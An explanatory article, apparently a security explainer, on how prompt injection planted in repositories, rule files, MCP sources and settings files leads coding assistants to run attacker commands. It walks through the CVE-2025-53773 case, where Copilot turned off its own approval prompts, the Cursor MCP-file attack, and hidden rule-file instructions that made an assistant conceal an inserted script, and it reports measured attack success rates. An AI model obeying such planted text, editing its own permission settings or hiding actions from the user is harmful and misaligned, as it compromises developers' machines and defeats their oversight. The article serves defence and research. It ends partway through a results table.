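# Remote code execution through coding assistants that read repositories and run shell commands

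## How text in a repository becomes a command on a developer's machine

A coding assistant is a program built on a language model that reads and edits a project's files and, in its agent mode, runs shell commands. Examples include GitHub Copilot (in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code, or VS Code), Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The shell is the text interface through which developers start programs, install packages and move files, so an assistant with a shell can do most of what its user can do at the keyboard. The assistant mostly reads text from a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and the history of its changes. Developers routinely copy, or "clone", repositories from strangers.

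Anyone who can write to such a repository can therefore leave text that somebody's assistant will later read, or a settings file that somebody's editor will later load. Either can cause a command to run on that person's machine. Security researchers call this remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker elsewhere gets code of their choice to run on the victim's computer. Outside researchers and vendors documented a series of such cases in 2025 and 2026, and the path from text to command is much the same across the products.

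### The loop

The language model only takes in and produces text. A separate program, called the harness, acts on the developer's machine. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in OpenAI's assistant. The harness combines the developer's request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder, and sends all of it to the model as a prompt. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model replies without a tool call.

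Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and lists the steps that the request "fix the failing tests" might trigger. The assistant runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. Apart from the developer's four-word request and the vendor's standing instructions, nearly everything the model works from comes from the project.

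Each step depends on the result of the last, so the order isn't fixed in advance, and an assistant may run dozens of steps before it returns control to the user. Bolin points out that each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, which reduces computation. A sentence the assistant read at step two is therefore still in the prompt at step thirty, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space.

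### Instructions and data in one stream

VS Code sends the standing instructions, the developer's question and the tool output to Copilot's servers in separate, labelled fields. The server then combines them into a single text prompt, as GitHub explained in *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* in August 2025. The labels still have some effect. In OpenAI's format, Bolin writes, each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have. But this weighting only makes some outcomes more likely than others, and a sentence with little weight can still steer the reply. GitHub's researcher found that tool output could make GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time, do something entirely different from what the user had requested.

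In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wants readers to stop relying on the comparison between the two attacks. In SQL injection, an old attack on databases, someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's input in a slot that the database engine can never interpret as a command. A language model has no such slot, because it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and no part of that text is inherently data or instruction.

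Prompt injection is planted text that a model reads and treats as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in files, web pages or tool results rather than from the user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The applicant doesn't need access to the recruiter's system. A coding assistant reads repositories and can run shell commands, so text planted in a repository can lead it to run commands on the developer's machine.

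### What the assistant reads

More of a project reaches the model than most developers would guess.

- Source files, with their comments. A compiler skips comments, but a model takes them in along with the code.
- README files and other documentation, which very often contain set-up instructions that the assistant has good reason to follow.
- Rule files, which give the assistant standing instructions for that project. Claude Code loads one called CLAUDE.md, or can read AGENTS.md in its place, and Cursor has a rules folder. Developers also download them ready-made: Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, drew their test material from a public collection of Cursor rules that more than 33,000 GitHub users had starred.
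- Issues and pull requests, the bug reports and proposed changes on a project's page. On a public project, strangers can usually write these. They tend to arrive through an MCP server, a helper program that gives an assistant extra tools through the Model Context Protocol.
- Error messages and command output, including whatever a third-party package prints while it installs or fails.
- The state of git, the program that tracks changes: the current branch, uncommitted edits, recent commit history.
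- Web pages. For most of these Claude Code has a separate model call read the page, and the main model receives only that call's answer, Anthropic writes in its security documentation.

File names can also carry instructions. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, a security advisory on version 0.28.0 of Copilot Chat, describes an attack that placed instructions only in a file's name. The name was included in the prompt, and the assistant followed the instructions, though not on every attempt.

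Rule files are meant to contain instructions, so an instruction planted in one doesn't depend on the model mistaking a remark for an order, as it would in a code comment. The model also has no way to check that the developer ever read the planted instruction.

### A harmless example

In this hypothetical example, a project contains a small library that formats dates. One of its test files opens with a comment to contributors that the tests need a set-up step and that the script for it is in the tools folder. The script prints "ready" and exits. A developer clones the library, sees a test fail and asks the assistant to fix the bug.

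1. The harness bundles the request with its standing instructions and its list of tools, and sends the bundle to the model.
2. The model's reply is a request to run the tests. The harness runs them, and the output, which includes the name of the failing test file, joins the prompt.
3. The next reply is a request to open that file. Neither VS Code nor Claude Code asks the developer before it reads a file inside the project, so the comment goes straight into the prompt.
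4. The model now has a goal from the developer (make the test pass) and a sentence from the file about what the tests need. Running the script is a natural next move. In an honest project it is the correct one.
5. The reply can go two ways. It may be a message that recommends the set-up script to the developer. Or it may be a request to run the script, in which case the harness consults its permission settings and either asks the developer or goes ahead.
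6. The script prints "ready", that word joins the prompt too, and the assistant gets on with the bug.

The developer gets a working test and one extra command in the terminal scrollback. The first five steps would be the same whatever the script did, so whoever controls the comment and the script controls what runs at step six.

Following a project's set-up notes is part of a coding assistant's job, and developers would complain if it ignored them. A planted note can be word for word the same as an honest one, with the malicious code in a script that nobody has opened. The attack doesn't need to work every time, because an attacker who plants text in a popular repository gets many tries. Liu and colleagues measured success rates as high as 84% for their planted instructions on assistants that could run commands without asking.

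### Three routes to execution

In the first of the three ways a command can start, the developer accepts it, either by copying it out of the chat or by answering yes to an approval prompt, which the assistant shows before it runs a command or changes a file. In an example from Anthropic's documentation on permissions, the prompt shows a short description, the command itself (`npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests) and four possible answers. Seeing the command doesn't tell the developer what it will do, because `npm test` runs whatever the project's package file defines under that name, so a familiar command can do something different in an unfamiliar repository. One of the four answers is yes, with no further questions for commands of that form. Claude Code saves that answer as a rule and applies it to later sessions anywhere in the same repository, so the developer may not be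 asked about such commands there again.

The assistant can also run the command without anyone approving it at that moment. This happens when the command is on a built-in read-only list, a saved rule covers it, a classifier has approved it, or the developer has turned off approval prompts. The motive is convenience. GitHub concedes that confirming every tool call would be tedious, and Liu and colleagues assume in their tests that developers have turned on automatic execution, which they describe as common practice. Claude Code's default has also moved in this direction. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, from version 2.1.283 interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in a mode where a second model reviews actions instead of the developer. Older descriptions of Claude Code as asking before each command now apply to Manual mode, which the developer has to select. Cursor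 still requires approval for terminal commands by default.

The remaining route goes through a settings file and involves no decision by the model. Project settings are files in a repository that configure the editor or assistant, and some can specify commands to run. These include VS Code's task files and the files that list MCP servers, since the editor starts a local server by running a command. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* lists MCP servers, skills and hooks among the customizations that can include code that runs in the developer's environment, and advises developers to review the MCP files before they trust a repository. Git also has hooks, which are scripts it runs at set points. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer before running any command that moves into another folder and then calls git, because that folder's hooks might run.

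The safeguard here is folder trust. The editor asks the developer once whether they trust a project folder, and the folder's settings take effect only if they say yes. Until then, VS Code opens the folder in a restricted mode that prevents tasks from running automatically and disables Copilot's chat. Cursor supports the same feature but leaves it off by default. Whether this one question offers enough protection is disputed. *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo Based Attacks* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026) reports an exchange in which a researcher argued that VS Code should warn specifically when a folder contains a task file. A VS Code team member replied that a change of default was planned for version 1.109, and cautioned against treating tasks as the only risk in a trusted folder.

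A model that better resisted planted instructions would reduce the risk from commands the model proposes, but not from commands in a settings file it never reads. An attack can also combine these two routes. A GitHub researcher got Copilot to edit a settings file containing the command that starts an MCP server. VS Code immediately reloaded the file and ran the new command before anyone could review the edit. VS Code has since stopped the assistant from editing files outside the open project.

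### Why it counts as remote, and with whose rights

This is called remote code execution because the attacker is remote, even though the command runs locally in the developer's own shell. In Liu and colleagues' threat model, attackers can change outside resources such as rule files but have no direct access to the developer's machine or editor, so they exert influence only through the text they plant. Security researchers also use the term for a document that takes over the computer of whoever opens it. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the blog of the security researcher Johann Rehberger, uses it in that sense for CVE-2025-53773 (a CVE number is the public identifier of a software vulnerability), a flaw that he describes as leading to full compromise of the developer's machine. The developer does have to clone the repository, open it and perhaps ask for something, which affects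 how likely an attack is to succeed, but the attacker still chooses the code.

The command runs with the rights of the developer's account. Anthropic describes the assistant's reach as "Any command you could run". In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder where it started, but a shell command that the developer has approved can write anywhere the account can. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that when an agent runs on a workstation without isolation, any data on the machine can be stolen, including passwords, source code and personal files, and stolen credentials can give access to other systems. A developer's account often holds keys to code hosting, cloud services and package registries, so an attacker may have little need for administrator rights on the laptop itself.

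### Whether the model can be fixed

Writing in December 2025, David C thought it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Researchers are trying to detect injection attempts, to train models to rank real instructions above anything in the data that resembles one, and to mark data as data. In his view, all of these methods overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. Models have changed since he wrote, and a lower failure rate would help developers, but it would not refute his argument, which rests on how these models process text and not on how often they fail.

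He proposes thinking of the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Unlike an ordinary confused deputy, which programmers can repair, a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the model can call. Protection then has to come from deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He also passes on the rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party.

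The rule is workable for a program that handles email, but it would severely limit a coding assistant. After reading a stranger's repository, the assistant would lose access to the shell, and with it the test suite, the package manager and much of the reason for using it. The vendors have instead kept the shell and put permission checks around it, without claiming that this solves the problem. Anthropic warns that "no system is completely immune", and GitHub says VS Code cannot control the mixing of legitimate instructions with untrusted data.

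Five layers of permission recur across the products.

| Layer | What it does | Where it bears |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The assistant asks the developer before it runs a command or changes a file. | Commands that the developer accepts |
| Allow rule | A setting lets commands that match a pattern run without an approval prompt. | Commands that the assistant runs itself |
| Folder trust | The editor or assistant asks once whether the developer trusts a project folder, and then applies the folder's settings. | Commands in settings files |
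| Automatic approval | A classifier, in place of the developer, decides whether each command may run. | Commands that the assistant runs itself |
| Sandbox | The operating system or a virtual machine limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. | Any command that starts inside it |

Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, not the model, enforces its permission rules. Planted text can therefore change what the model attempts but cannot by itself change what the harness allows, though this protection may fail if the assistant can edit the harness's settings. OpenAI divides the controls in Codex into an approval policy, which determines when the assistant must ask for permission, and a sandbox mode, which determines what a command can technically do. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* notes that a tool's results can themselves contain injection attempts, so requiring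 approval for a tool also partly controls the content it brings back.

These layers differ considerably in strength. Cursor describes its run modes, which range from a list of allowed commands to a classifier that reviews commands, as "best-effort guardrails". Automatic approval does not fit well with the NCSC's advice, because David C calls for safeguards that are not language models, and the classifier is a language model. Anthropic says its version reduces approval prompts but does not guarantee safety. A sandbox comes closest to following the advice, but only for commands that run inside it. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox covers the assistant's own shell tool and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails.

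## GitHub Copilot, 2025: an assistant that could switch off its own approval prompts

In mid-2025, GitHub Copilot asked the developer for approval before running a shell command, but it edited project files without asking. One of those files could hold a setting that turned off the approval prompts. Text planted in a repository could get Copilot to change that setting and then run a command without approval. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in August 2025.

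Johann Rehberger writes on Embrace The Red that he found the flaw after noticing that Copilot's agent mode could create and change files in the workspace (the project folder open in VS Code) without approval, and that it saved the changes to disk immediately. He then looked for VS Code features that took their settings from that folder, and found an experimental setting, `chat.tools.autoApprove`, that switched off every confirmation, including those for shell commands and web browsing. Developers call this "YOLO mode", from "you only live once".

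### From planted text to a running command

The attack had four steps, and each needed something from the model or from VS Code.

1. Copilot had to read the planted text and act on it. Rehberger used a comment in a source file because that was easiest to test, but anything else that Copilot read would also do. In Persistent Security's *Part III*, a write-up from the firm of the researcher Markus Vervier, the text sat in the README of an otherwise clean project, and the developer only had to ask Copilot to review the code. The developer also had to have trusted the folder, since Copilot's chat doesn't run in restricted mode.
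2. Copilot had to be able to write the project's settings file without a question. It could, and if the file didn't exist yet, Copilot created it.
3. VS Code had to accept the setting from a project file and apply it at once. It did both. The setting was experimental, but it came with the ordinary version of VS Code, and Rehberger hadn't opted in to anything.
4. The model had to go on and request the command. With the prompts off, VS Code ran it under the developer's account. The planted text could name different commands for Windows, macOS and Linux.

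Rehberger's first demonstration opened the calculator, which is the usual harmless way to prove that an attacker's code has run. In a later demonstration, Copilot downloaded malware and connected the machine to a remote server that could send it more commands.

A more resistant model might have ignored the planted text or refused to run the final command. The attack also depended on two design decisions, which let the assistant write files without approval and let a project-level setting turn off approval prompts. Changing either one would have stopped the attack regardless of how the model behaved.

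### Why file edits got no prompt

Agent mode makes small changes to many files, one step at a time, and GitHub says this is why it saves them automatically. VS Code then showed the developer each change, with buttons to keep or undo it. The change was already on disk, so choosing "keep" left the file as it was.

Saving edits before the developer reviews them is reasonable for source code, because a bad edit usually does no harm until somebody runs the program, and the developer can undo it before then. But VS Code reloads a settings file whenever it changes, so by the time the developer saw the edit, the approval prompts could be off and the command finished. Undoing the edit would not reverse what the command had done to the machine.

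The approval prompt before commands therefore gave less protection than it seemed to. An assistant that can write any file in a project without approval can in effect run commands without approval too, if one of those files controls whether commands need it.

Removing that one setting would not have been enough either. When Microsoft asked Rehberger whether he had anything to add, he looked further and found other files that Copilot could write to and that could lead to code execution, including VS Code's task files and the list of MCP servers. He also pointed out that developers often use several assistants in one project. One assistant could then add an allow rule or an MCP server to another's configuration.

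### Discovery and fix

Several people found the problem within about a month or two. The GitHub researcher who made Copilot rewrite an MCP server's start command had put the dates 27 and 28 May 2025 in his test text, so he probably found it first. Persistent Security reported its version to Microsoft, GitHub and GitLab in June. Rehberger sent his report on 29 June and credits Vervier and another researcher, Ari Marzouk, with finding the flaw in parallel. Microsoft reproduced the attack, and a few weeks later told Rehberger that it was already tracking the issue and would patch it by August. Rehberger thinks threat modelling, in which designers list the ways an attacker could misuse a system, should easily catch such flaws.

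Microsoft published the CVE on 12 August 2025, its monthly patch day. The official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14.0 up to the fix in 17.14.12. Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, which is a separate program, so a VS Code user who checked the record would have found no version number to compare with their own.

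Rehberger wrote that the August patch release fixed the flaw, but the timing is less clear for VS Code itself. That month, GitHub described a new confirmation before edits to sensitive files as available only in Insiders, the preview build. It reached the ordinary build with VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), released on 11 September. Apart from the ban on edits outside the workspace, it is unclear from the public accounts what had changed in the ordinary build before then. That ban would not have stopped Rehberger's attack, because the settings file he used was inside the workspace.

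### How well the attack worked

A visible comment telling an assistant to change its settings was dependable but easy to spot, so Rehberger also tried writing the instruction in invisible Unicode characters. This worked several times, but he calls it very unreliable. Models often refused the hidden instruction, some were not vulnerable to it at all, and VS Code usually displayed a warning about the characters.

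GitHub's researcher found that models often ignored malicious instructions in visible text at first, and that an attacker had to adjust the wording. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to him to be the best trained to resist, but he could still trick it reliably. VS Code ran its models at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from their replies, so wording that worked once was likely to work again. An attacker could have tuned the text on their own copy of VS Code before planting it. Persistent Security got its attack to work with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini, including after translating the planted text into other languages. Persistent Security and Rehberger both describe successful demonstrations, which show that the attack was possible but not how often it would have succeeded against ordinary users.

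They both warned that the attack could spread by itself. Code running on one developer's machine could insert the same text into that developer's other repositories, where colleagues' assistants would read it. Persistent Security recorded a demonstration in which planted text copied itself from a submodule (a repository nested inside another) into the main project. Nobody has described an actual outbreak. On 13 August the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the record kept by MITRE, listing no exploitation and rating the attack "not automatable" and its technical impact "total". The "not automatable" rating is hard to reconcile with the warnings about self-spreading, unless CISA was considering that each new developer still has to open the project and ask the assistant for something. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10.

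### The same fault in Cursor

Cursor already had part of the protection that Copilot lacked. According to *CVE-2025-54135 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, versions below 1.3.9 let the assistant write most workspace files without approval. The assistant needed approval to edit an existing dotfile (a file whose name begins with a dot, which by convention holds configuration), but not to create a new one.

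This rule covered the file that lists a project's MCP servers. If a project had no such file, planted text could get Cursor to create one that gave the attacker's command as the way to start a server. Cursor then ran the command. This attack took one step fewer than the one on Copilot because the model didn't have to request a command after changing the file.

The research team Aim Labs discovered the flaw and named it CurXecute. According to SC Media's *Cursor flaw risks RCE from prompt injections on MCP server, researchers say*, the planted text in the team's demonstration arrived through an MCP server connected to an outside service such as Slack, not through a malicious repository. An attacker might therefore only have needed to post a message where the assistant would read it. Aim Labs also told SecurityWeek that edits to the MCP file took effect before the user had accepted them, the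 same weakness that made Copilot's "keep" button useless. *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives the publication date as 5 August, a week before Microsoft published the Copilot flaw.

### Marzouk's survey

Marzouk spent about six months looking for similar problems across the market and published the results in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster (an IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with build and debugging tools). The Hacker News (2025) reported more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of them with CVE numbers, in products including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk was most surprised that "multiple universal attack chains affected each and every AI IDE tested".

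The total includes attacks that steal data without running any code, and one product can account for several CVEs, so it is not a count of assistants that could rewrite their own permissions. Each attack combines a prompt injection with a legitimate feature of the editor. For instance, reloading a settings file the moment it changes was a harmless convenience while only the developer edited it. This reliance on legitimate features may be why the same fault turned up in products from so many companies, and why fixing it one setting at a time is slow.

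### Keeping an assistant away from its own permissions

The general fix is to prevent an assistant from editing the files that define what it may do. A vendor can require the developer to approve any such edit, or it can ignore permissions stored anywhere the assistant can write. The second approach is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a complete list of dangerous files or on a developer reading a dialog carefully. VS Code now does some of both.

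Since version 1.104, released in September 2025, the assistant has asked before editing dotfiles, common system folders or anything outside the workspace, and developers can add patterns for other files. The same release renamed the setting behind YOLO mode to `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` without carrying over old values, so everyone who had it on had to turn it on again. It also added a warning the first time the mode is used. The VS Code team explained that people had been enabling the setting without thinking hard enough about the consequences, some because they mistakenly believed they needed it to approve terminal commands automatically.

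Two months later, VS Code's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025), an advisory of 11 November on CVE-2025-62222, described a gap in the new confirmation prompt. In Copilot Chat 0.32.4 and earlier, planted text could still get the assistant to change the project's settings file. Version 0.32.5 fixed this by treating the creation of a file like a modification. Cursor had closed essentially the same gap that summer. On the same day, VS Code published a second advisory under the same title for CVE-2025-62449, which was fixed by validating the file paths that the assistant passes to its editing tools.

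By 2026 VS Code had also moved some permissions out of the assistant's reach. Copilot sessions now run in a component called the Agent Host. On the developer's own machine, it takes saved approvals for terminal commands and web addresses from the developer's user settings, not the project's. "Workspace settings are not copied," Microsoft writes. According to VS Code's security guidance, the built-in editing tools can write only inside the workspace, so an allow rule that an assistant adds to a project's settings shouldn't reach the Agent Host. Sessions on the older Local harness, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, can still keep approvals in the workspace in some cases.

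Much still depends on the prompt that asks developers to approve edits to sensitive files, and it isn't certain that every developer sees it. The 1.104 release notes describe the protection as on by default, but VS Code's *AI settings reference* lists an empty default for the setting that controls it. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that file edits might be approved automatically and tells developers to configure the protection where they need it. A cautious team would set the file patterns explicitly.

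Even with the patterns in place, the assistant can edit a protected file without asking if the session is at the "Allow all" permission level, if global auto-approval is on, or if there is a saved approval for that exact file. Sessions that work in a separate Git worktree, a second working copy of the project, always run at "Allow all". VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* cautions that the patterns don't cover every write made by terminal commands or other tools. VS Code checks terminal commands for file writes, but by default it asks only about writes outside the workspace, and the settings file that Rehberger used was inside it. VS Code's sandbox confines shell commands and the processes they start, but the assistant's own editing tools run outside it.

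When a developer trusts a project folder, that trust extends to any server listed in the project's MCP configuration file. An experimental setting, on by default, starts new or changed servers automatically. If an assistant adds a server to that file in a trusted project, the confirmation prompt before the edit may be the developer's only chance to stop the server's command from running.

GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference* describes an option that lets organizations turn off the most dangerous setting, global auto-approval, in VS Code. Neither the developer nor the assistant can then turn it back on. The option is less restrictive in Copilot's command-line version, where it blocks the switch that allows everything at once, but a user can still pass the separate switches that allow all tools and all file paths.

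## How often assistants obey planted instructions

Researchers test attacks like those on Copilot and Cursor by planting instructions hundreds of times. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the assistant does what the attacker wanted. Published rates for coding assistants range from 84% in a 2025 experiment to zero in a July 2026 test. Models improved between the two tests, but the tests also used different attacks and different definitions of success, so the gap between the rates doesn't measure that improvement.

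Even a low success rate can produce many victims. If 10,000 developers' assistants read the same planted text and 0.5% of them obey it, the attacker compromises 50 machines. An attacker targeting one particular developer has to try repeatedly. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 1% chance per try gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. For this reason, some researchers also report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which is usually much higher than the success rate per attempt.

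### The AIShellJack experiment

The 84% figure comes from AIShellJack, the testing program that Liu and colleagues built for their September 2025 paper. The program plants an instruction in a rule file, opens a project in the editor, types a request into the chat and records every command the assistant runs.

The researchers took their attacks from Atomic Red Team, an open library of small scripts that security teams use to check whether their monitoring software detects an intrusion. Each script corresponds to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. This gave them 314 payloads (planted instructions) covering 70 techniques on Linux. Most payloads described an action in neutral technical language and left the assistant to work out the command. The researchers removed words that would have revealed the purpose, such as "adversary" and "steal", and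 wrapped each description in the same short text, which presented the action as a necessary part of the job.

The researchers put the payloads into five rule files from the public Cursor collection and paired each file with a popular open-source project of the same kind. Two of the projects were in Python, and the others were in TypeScript, C++ and JavaScript. The developer always asked the assistant to refactor the code (tidy its structure without changing what it does) according to the rules, and the assistant had three minutes to do it.

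The researchers tested Cursor on all five projects in its Auto setting, which chooses a model automatically. On the TypeScript project, they also tested Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in both Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They ran every payload once in each of these nine combinations of project, editor and model setting, for a total of 2,826 runs. Both editors ran commands without approval prompts.

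### What counted as a success

A program compared the assistant's commands with the command in the attack library. It split both into words, treated 26 pairs of words as equivalent, and recognised 13 kinds of routine set-up command, such as moving to another folder. It counted a run as a success if at least a fifth of the expected words appeared, or if any matching word was not part of a set-up command.

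That standard is lenient, so two of the researchers checked 339 randomly chosen results by hand. The program had classified 99.1% of them correctly. Of the successful attacks they checked, 89.6% had carried out the whole intended action, while the others stopped partway. If the same share held at the top success rate of 84.1%, about 75% of payloads would be fully carried out.

Some of the actions also looked harmless. One payload asked for a list of the machine's environment variables, which developers often check when a program is misconfigured. An assistant that obeys such a request might still refuse to install a back door, so the rates for individual attack goals are more informative than the overall rate.

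### Differences between editors, models and goals

In Cursor's Auto setting, the success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. The programming language made no consistent difference, although the two Python projects also had different rule files and code. The results below compare the editors and models on the TypeScript project.

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
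| Chosen by the editor (Auto) | 83.4% | not tested |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% | 41.1% |

Liu and colleagues give two figures for Gemini in Cursor. The lower one is probably right, because it and the failures they list beside it add up to 100%.

The choice of editor mattered more than the choice of model. Gemini's rate was more than 30 percentage points lower in Copilot than in Cursor, and Claude's was 17 points lower. Gemini obeyed more often than Claude in Cursor but less often in Copilot. How often a model obeys therefore depends partly on the harness around it. The harness's standing instructions or the way it presents the rule file may be responsible, but the experiment couldn't separate these causes. In most of the Copilot runs where Gemini didn't obey, it still ran commands, but only ones that the refactoring needed.

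By goal, again in Cursor's Auto setting, the averages over the five projects were:

- 91.1% for discovery, which means finding out what is on the machine
- 71.5% for privilege escalation, or gaining more rights than the account has
- 68.2% for access to passwords and other credentials
- 62.7% for persistence, which keeps the attacker's access alive after the session ends
- 55.6% for exfiltration, or sending data out

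Attacks with more plainly harmful goals succeeded less often, but still more than half the time. The exfiltration figure is based on only nine payloads, and the highest rate, 93.3% for gaining initial access, is based on only three.

Because the payloads described goals, the assistant could also adapt to the machine it was on. When one payload contained an instruction to look for cloud credentials, Cursor first searched the entire disk and then narrowed the search to the folders where users keep their files. An attacker who plants a fixed script has to guess in advance where to search.

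In a smaller experiment with 20 payloads, Liu and colleagues varied the developer's request and the attacker's wording. The wording had a much larger effect. Of four alternative wordings, one succeeded with 19 payloads, one with 17, one with a single payload, and one with none. When the request varied, between 15 and 19 payloads succeeded, whether or not the developer mentioned the rule file and even when the task was only to rewrite the README.

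### How far the 2025 figures reach

For a developer who kept approval prompts on, these rates are closer to a measure of how often the assistant would have asked to run the attacker's command. Liu and colleagues also tried to get around the approval prompt by planting text that told the assistant to put the command into one of the project's own program files. In 277 of 314 runs (88.2%), the file contained the attacker's code, which would run the next time the developer started the program. A developer who reviewed the edit could still catch it.

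The experiment tested only rule files, and its standard request told the assistant to follow them, so the same payloads might succeed less often in a code comment or a bug report. Other researchers have since studied poisoned tool descriptions, reusable skills, issues, pull requests and build workflows. *CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks that reach a coding assistant while it is working, lists these studies.

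The figures may be too low because the payloads used direct, undisguised language and the researchers ran each one only once, whereas a real attacker could keep rewording until something worked. But the models were the leading ones of mid-2025, and both vendors have replaced them several times since. The 41% to 84% range is best read as describing 2025 assistants that ran commands freely and trusted their rule files.

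### Why rule files make a strong carrier

Half a year before AIShellJack, *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) described how an attacker could exploit rule files. Pillar Security, the security company where Karliner works, named the technique "Rules File Backdoor".

Teams keep rule files in shared repositories and copy them from public collections, starter kits and forums. Most people regard these files as harmless configuration and don't review them as they would code. A poisoned file affects every later session of everyone who works on the project, and it often survives when somebody forks the project (makes their own copy to develop further). It can take effect without the developer asking about any particular file, which fits with the AIShellJack tests, where what the developer requested made little difference.

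Karliner's demonstration also concealed the instructions, writing them in invisible Unicode characters inside a rule file that looked like ordinary advice on web pages. When Karliner asked Cursor for a simple web page, it added a script from a site under the attacker's control. Cursor didn't mention the script in its reply because the hidden text included an instruction not to. The same approach worked in GitHub Copilot, and the characters were also invisible on the GitHub page where maintainers review proposed changes.

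In these demonstrations, the assistant wrote malicious code into the project but didn't run any shell commands, so the first victims would be the users of the finished software. The demonstrations also don't establish how often assistants obey planted instructions. Rehberger found invisible instructions very unreliable when he tried them on Copilot a few months later.

Cursor told Pillar Security in March 2025 that the risk was the users' responsibility, and maintained this position after seeing more detail. GitHub at first replied that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May it added a warning to its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning helps against hidden text, but an attacker can also write an instruction in plain English deep in a long file that nobody reads, and AIShellJack's payloads were not concealed.

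### Tests of newer assistants on coding work

Rates measured in 2026 were lower, though still well above zero. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) includes 30 cases in which emails, files or web pages contain planted instructions. Codex with GPT-5.4 obeyed them in seven cases (23.3%) and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five (16.7%), too small a difference to rank the two. Claude Code also scored only 36.7% on the benchmark's measure of useful work, compared with 70% for Codex. An assistant that gets less done has fewer occasions to obey a planted instruction, so its attack success rate can be low even if it is no better at resisting attacks.

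A test can also check whether an assistant reports attacks that aren't there. *CodeIPI*, a public test from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a model a shell inside a sealed container and 45 coding samples, of which 35 contain a planted instruction and 10 are clean. In the April 2026 version, no model raised a false alarm on the clean samples.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, asked what happens when the attacker plants malicious code instead of an instruction. This is the situation of the harmless example in which an assistant ran a project's set-up script, except that the script is no longer harmless. They altered the build or test files of 20 real repositories, gave the assistant ordinary jobs, and counted a success when a secret they had placed in the container reached a mock server. There were no approval prompts. In 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4,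 the success rate depended heavily on the job:

| Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that the developer's request made little difference. The results differ because the attacks were planted in different kinds of file. An assistant reads a rule file whatever the task is, but malicious code in a test file does nothing until somebody runs the tests.

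Reading the poisoned file first did little to protect the developer. When Codex had read it, the attack still succeeded in 51.3% of test-running jobs and 26.4% of installation jobs. In one repository, Codex inspected the package file before installing the project, noticed a suspicious hook and warned the user. When asked to run the tests in the same repository, it treated a poisoned test file as a normal part of the test setup and ran it.

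Zhu and colleagues also gave the assistant security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. The assistant then raised more warnings, but the attack success rate didn't fall significantly, often because the warning came after the code had run. A shorter, vaguer request reduced the success rate a little. In the example they examined, the assistant made fewer tool calls and never reached the poisoned tests. In a smaller comparison of assistants, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant, and running the tests remained the riskiest task for all of them.

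### A stronger attacker on coding tasks

Vendors test their own models too, and publish some results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a coding test with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had improved its attacks against earlier models on 40 coding scenarios. It then got 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Anthropic ran the test with and without its probes, which scan incoming text for signs of an injection before the model acts on it. These are the results for models that reason at length before they act:

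| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
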